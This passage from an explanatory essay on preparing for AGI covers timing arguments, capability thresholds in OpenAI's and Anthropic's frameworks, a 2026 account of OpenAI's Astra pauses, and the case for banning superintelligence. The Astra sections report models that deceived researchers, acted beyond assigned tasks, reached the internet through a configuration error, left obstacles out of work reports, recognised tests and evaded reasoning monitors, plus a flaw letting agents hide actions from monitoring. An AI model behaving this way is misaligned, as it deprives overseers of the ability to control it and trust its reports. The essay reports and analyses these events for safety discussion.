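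Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, thinks that people who wait to prepare for AGI will probably wait too long. In an online argument with someone who considered AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely, he called it a terrible rule to start preparing only when the time left before AGI equals the time that preparation takes, because nobody will know either number until it is too late. Suppose preparation takes ten years, and the best guess is that AGI is fifteen years away. Under the rule, the planner would wait five years. But if there is also a 20% chance that AGI is less than ten years away, there is a 20% chance that the planner is already late.

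Byrnes also complains that people treat any doubt about a danger as a reason to ignore it, though nobody would leave a heater next to the curtains just because it might not start a fire. He doubts that language models will ever become AGI and studies how to align other kinds of AI. He says his research would be much the same whenever AGI arrived, so it is an example of preparation that doesn't depend on predicting the date.

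AGI might appear suddenly from a combination of existing methods, or slowly over a century as engineers learn to simulate ever larger brains, and it would be hard to find one plan that suits both cases without backfiring in either. This is a good objection to ambitious plans such as a new world agency, but a weaker one to protecting whistleblowers or paying alignment researchers. Ball and Byrnes disagree less than it seems, because Ball wants to delay laws that are hard to reverse, and most of what Byrnes wants to start now is research.

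### Thresholds

A developer sets a threshold by naming a dangerous ability in advance and committing to certain safeguards if a model turns out to have it. The developer does not have to predict whether or when that will happen.

Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, because they might do damage before anyone outside the company has used them.

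Thresholds work only for dangers that somebody has listed, and only if tests detect the dangerous ability in time. AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes such abilities harder to detect. One response is to make the tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour made with a simulation based on the company's own coding traffic.

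The company that sets a threshold usually also decides whether its model has reached it, and can change what happens if it has. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, removing its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

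There is a serious argument for what Anthropic did. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may build the most capable system. But every company in a close race can make the same argument. Since a pause would matter most in a close race, a promise that lapses under competition protects people mainly when there is less need for it.

### OpenAI's thresholds and pauses in 2026

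OpenAI's framework got its hardest test so far in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and press reports describe the following sequence of events.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical, and paused internal Astra work that lacked stronger controls |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in part of its training |
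| 1 September | Classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber abilities |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Paused training of its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Because of the threshold, OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. But the company didn't treat "Critical" as a reason to withhold the model altogether. Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that the release began about a month after the August pause.

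OpenAI's first Critical classification also came late, seven weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A capability threshold by itself could not have prevented that attack, which resulted from running capable agents without the usual safeguards.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about. OpenAI fixed these and cut the models off from the internet before it resumed training. Such testing is a practical way to prepare for unforeseen attacks, since defenders only have to run the agents and see what they find. It can't show that the agents found every flaw or tried their hardest.

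Outsiders had reason for doubt. The Straits Times article describes an earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research that found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The pause in training was also short, ending less than two weeks after the incident.

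OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Despite fierce commercial competition, OpenAI held back a finished product because of how it behaved, which many pessimists would not have expected.

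Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT customers. Its safety record is mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model more often leaves out obstacles it met when describing its work and, in early tests, was worse at resisting attempts to get around its rules. The omissions resemble one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's comparison with GPT-6 doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse than GPT-6.1.

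GPT-6.2 Astra is also more capable. In an internal test with recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help make better AI. Before OpenAI expanded its own use of the model, it built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them.

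OpenAI also tightened the limits on cyber help. It admits that this blocks some legitimate security research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work. The limits therefore slow some of the people repairing software as well as attackers, which is the drawback that Kapoor and Narayanan expect from restrictions.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the model's safety report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached the High level for self-improvement, but does not expect the extra monitoring to be enough "if it mattered most". He points out that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both changes make it harder to tell whether a later model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's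 preparations have so far led to delays and restrictions, but each new model makes the tests they rely on less trustworthy.

### Not building it

Aguirre and Yampolskiy would rather nobody built AGI. This position requires little prediction, because one can judge the risk too high without knowing what the system would do.

Aguirre thinks that ordinary preparation will fail even if AGI can be controlled. He suggests asking three questions about each danger, such as mass surveillance or the replacement of most workers: whether AGI would make it possible on a new scale, whether anyone would benefit from it, and whether existing institutions would prevent it. If the answers are yes, yes and no, there is a serious problem. Safeguards that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb won't prevent these harms, because they come from using the system in permitted and profitable ways. He accepts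 that people could perhaps adapt to such changes, but only with much more time.

Aguirre also argues that nobody should want to win the race. *Keep the Future Human* lists four ways the race could end. The competitors could agree to stop or be made to stop, one of them could win and stop the others, they could destroy each other's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, a country would have to prevent its rivals from ever catching up, and those rivals have nuclear weapons and would see the attempt coming. If he is right, an agreement to stop is in everyone's interest. His account may be too stark, because countries have lived with rivals who had more powerful weapons without attacking them.

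A milder proposal is to ban superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Tegmark argued for such a ban and Ball against it in a debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. A conditional ban suits people who are unsure whether they are in case B or case C, since it gives them time to find out. But researchers may struggle to reach a consensus about a machine that nobody is allowed to build, and if the pessimists are right, there will never be a consensus and the ban will be permanent.

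The practical objection to all such bans is that they would be hard to enforce. Aguirre proposes limiting the computing power that developers may use, which inspectors can measure because it requires large data centres and specialised chips. However, algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued, training a given system would take a ninth of the computing power after two years and about an eightieth after four. The limit would therefore have to keep falling, until it affected laboratories much smaller than the ones that worry people now.

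Even if a ban named specific abilities instead of "AGI", lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the benefit to give up, because a system that could run a laboratory without supervision might develop cures as well as new diseases. The case for a ban depends on how likely C is and whether other countries would comply.
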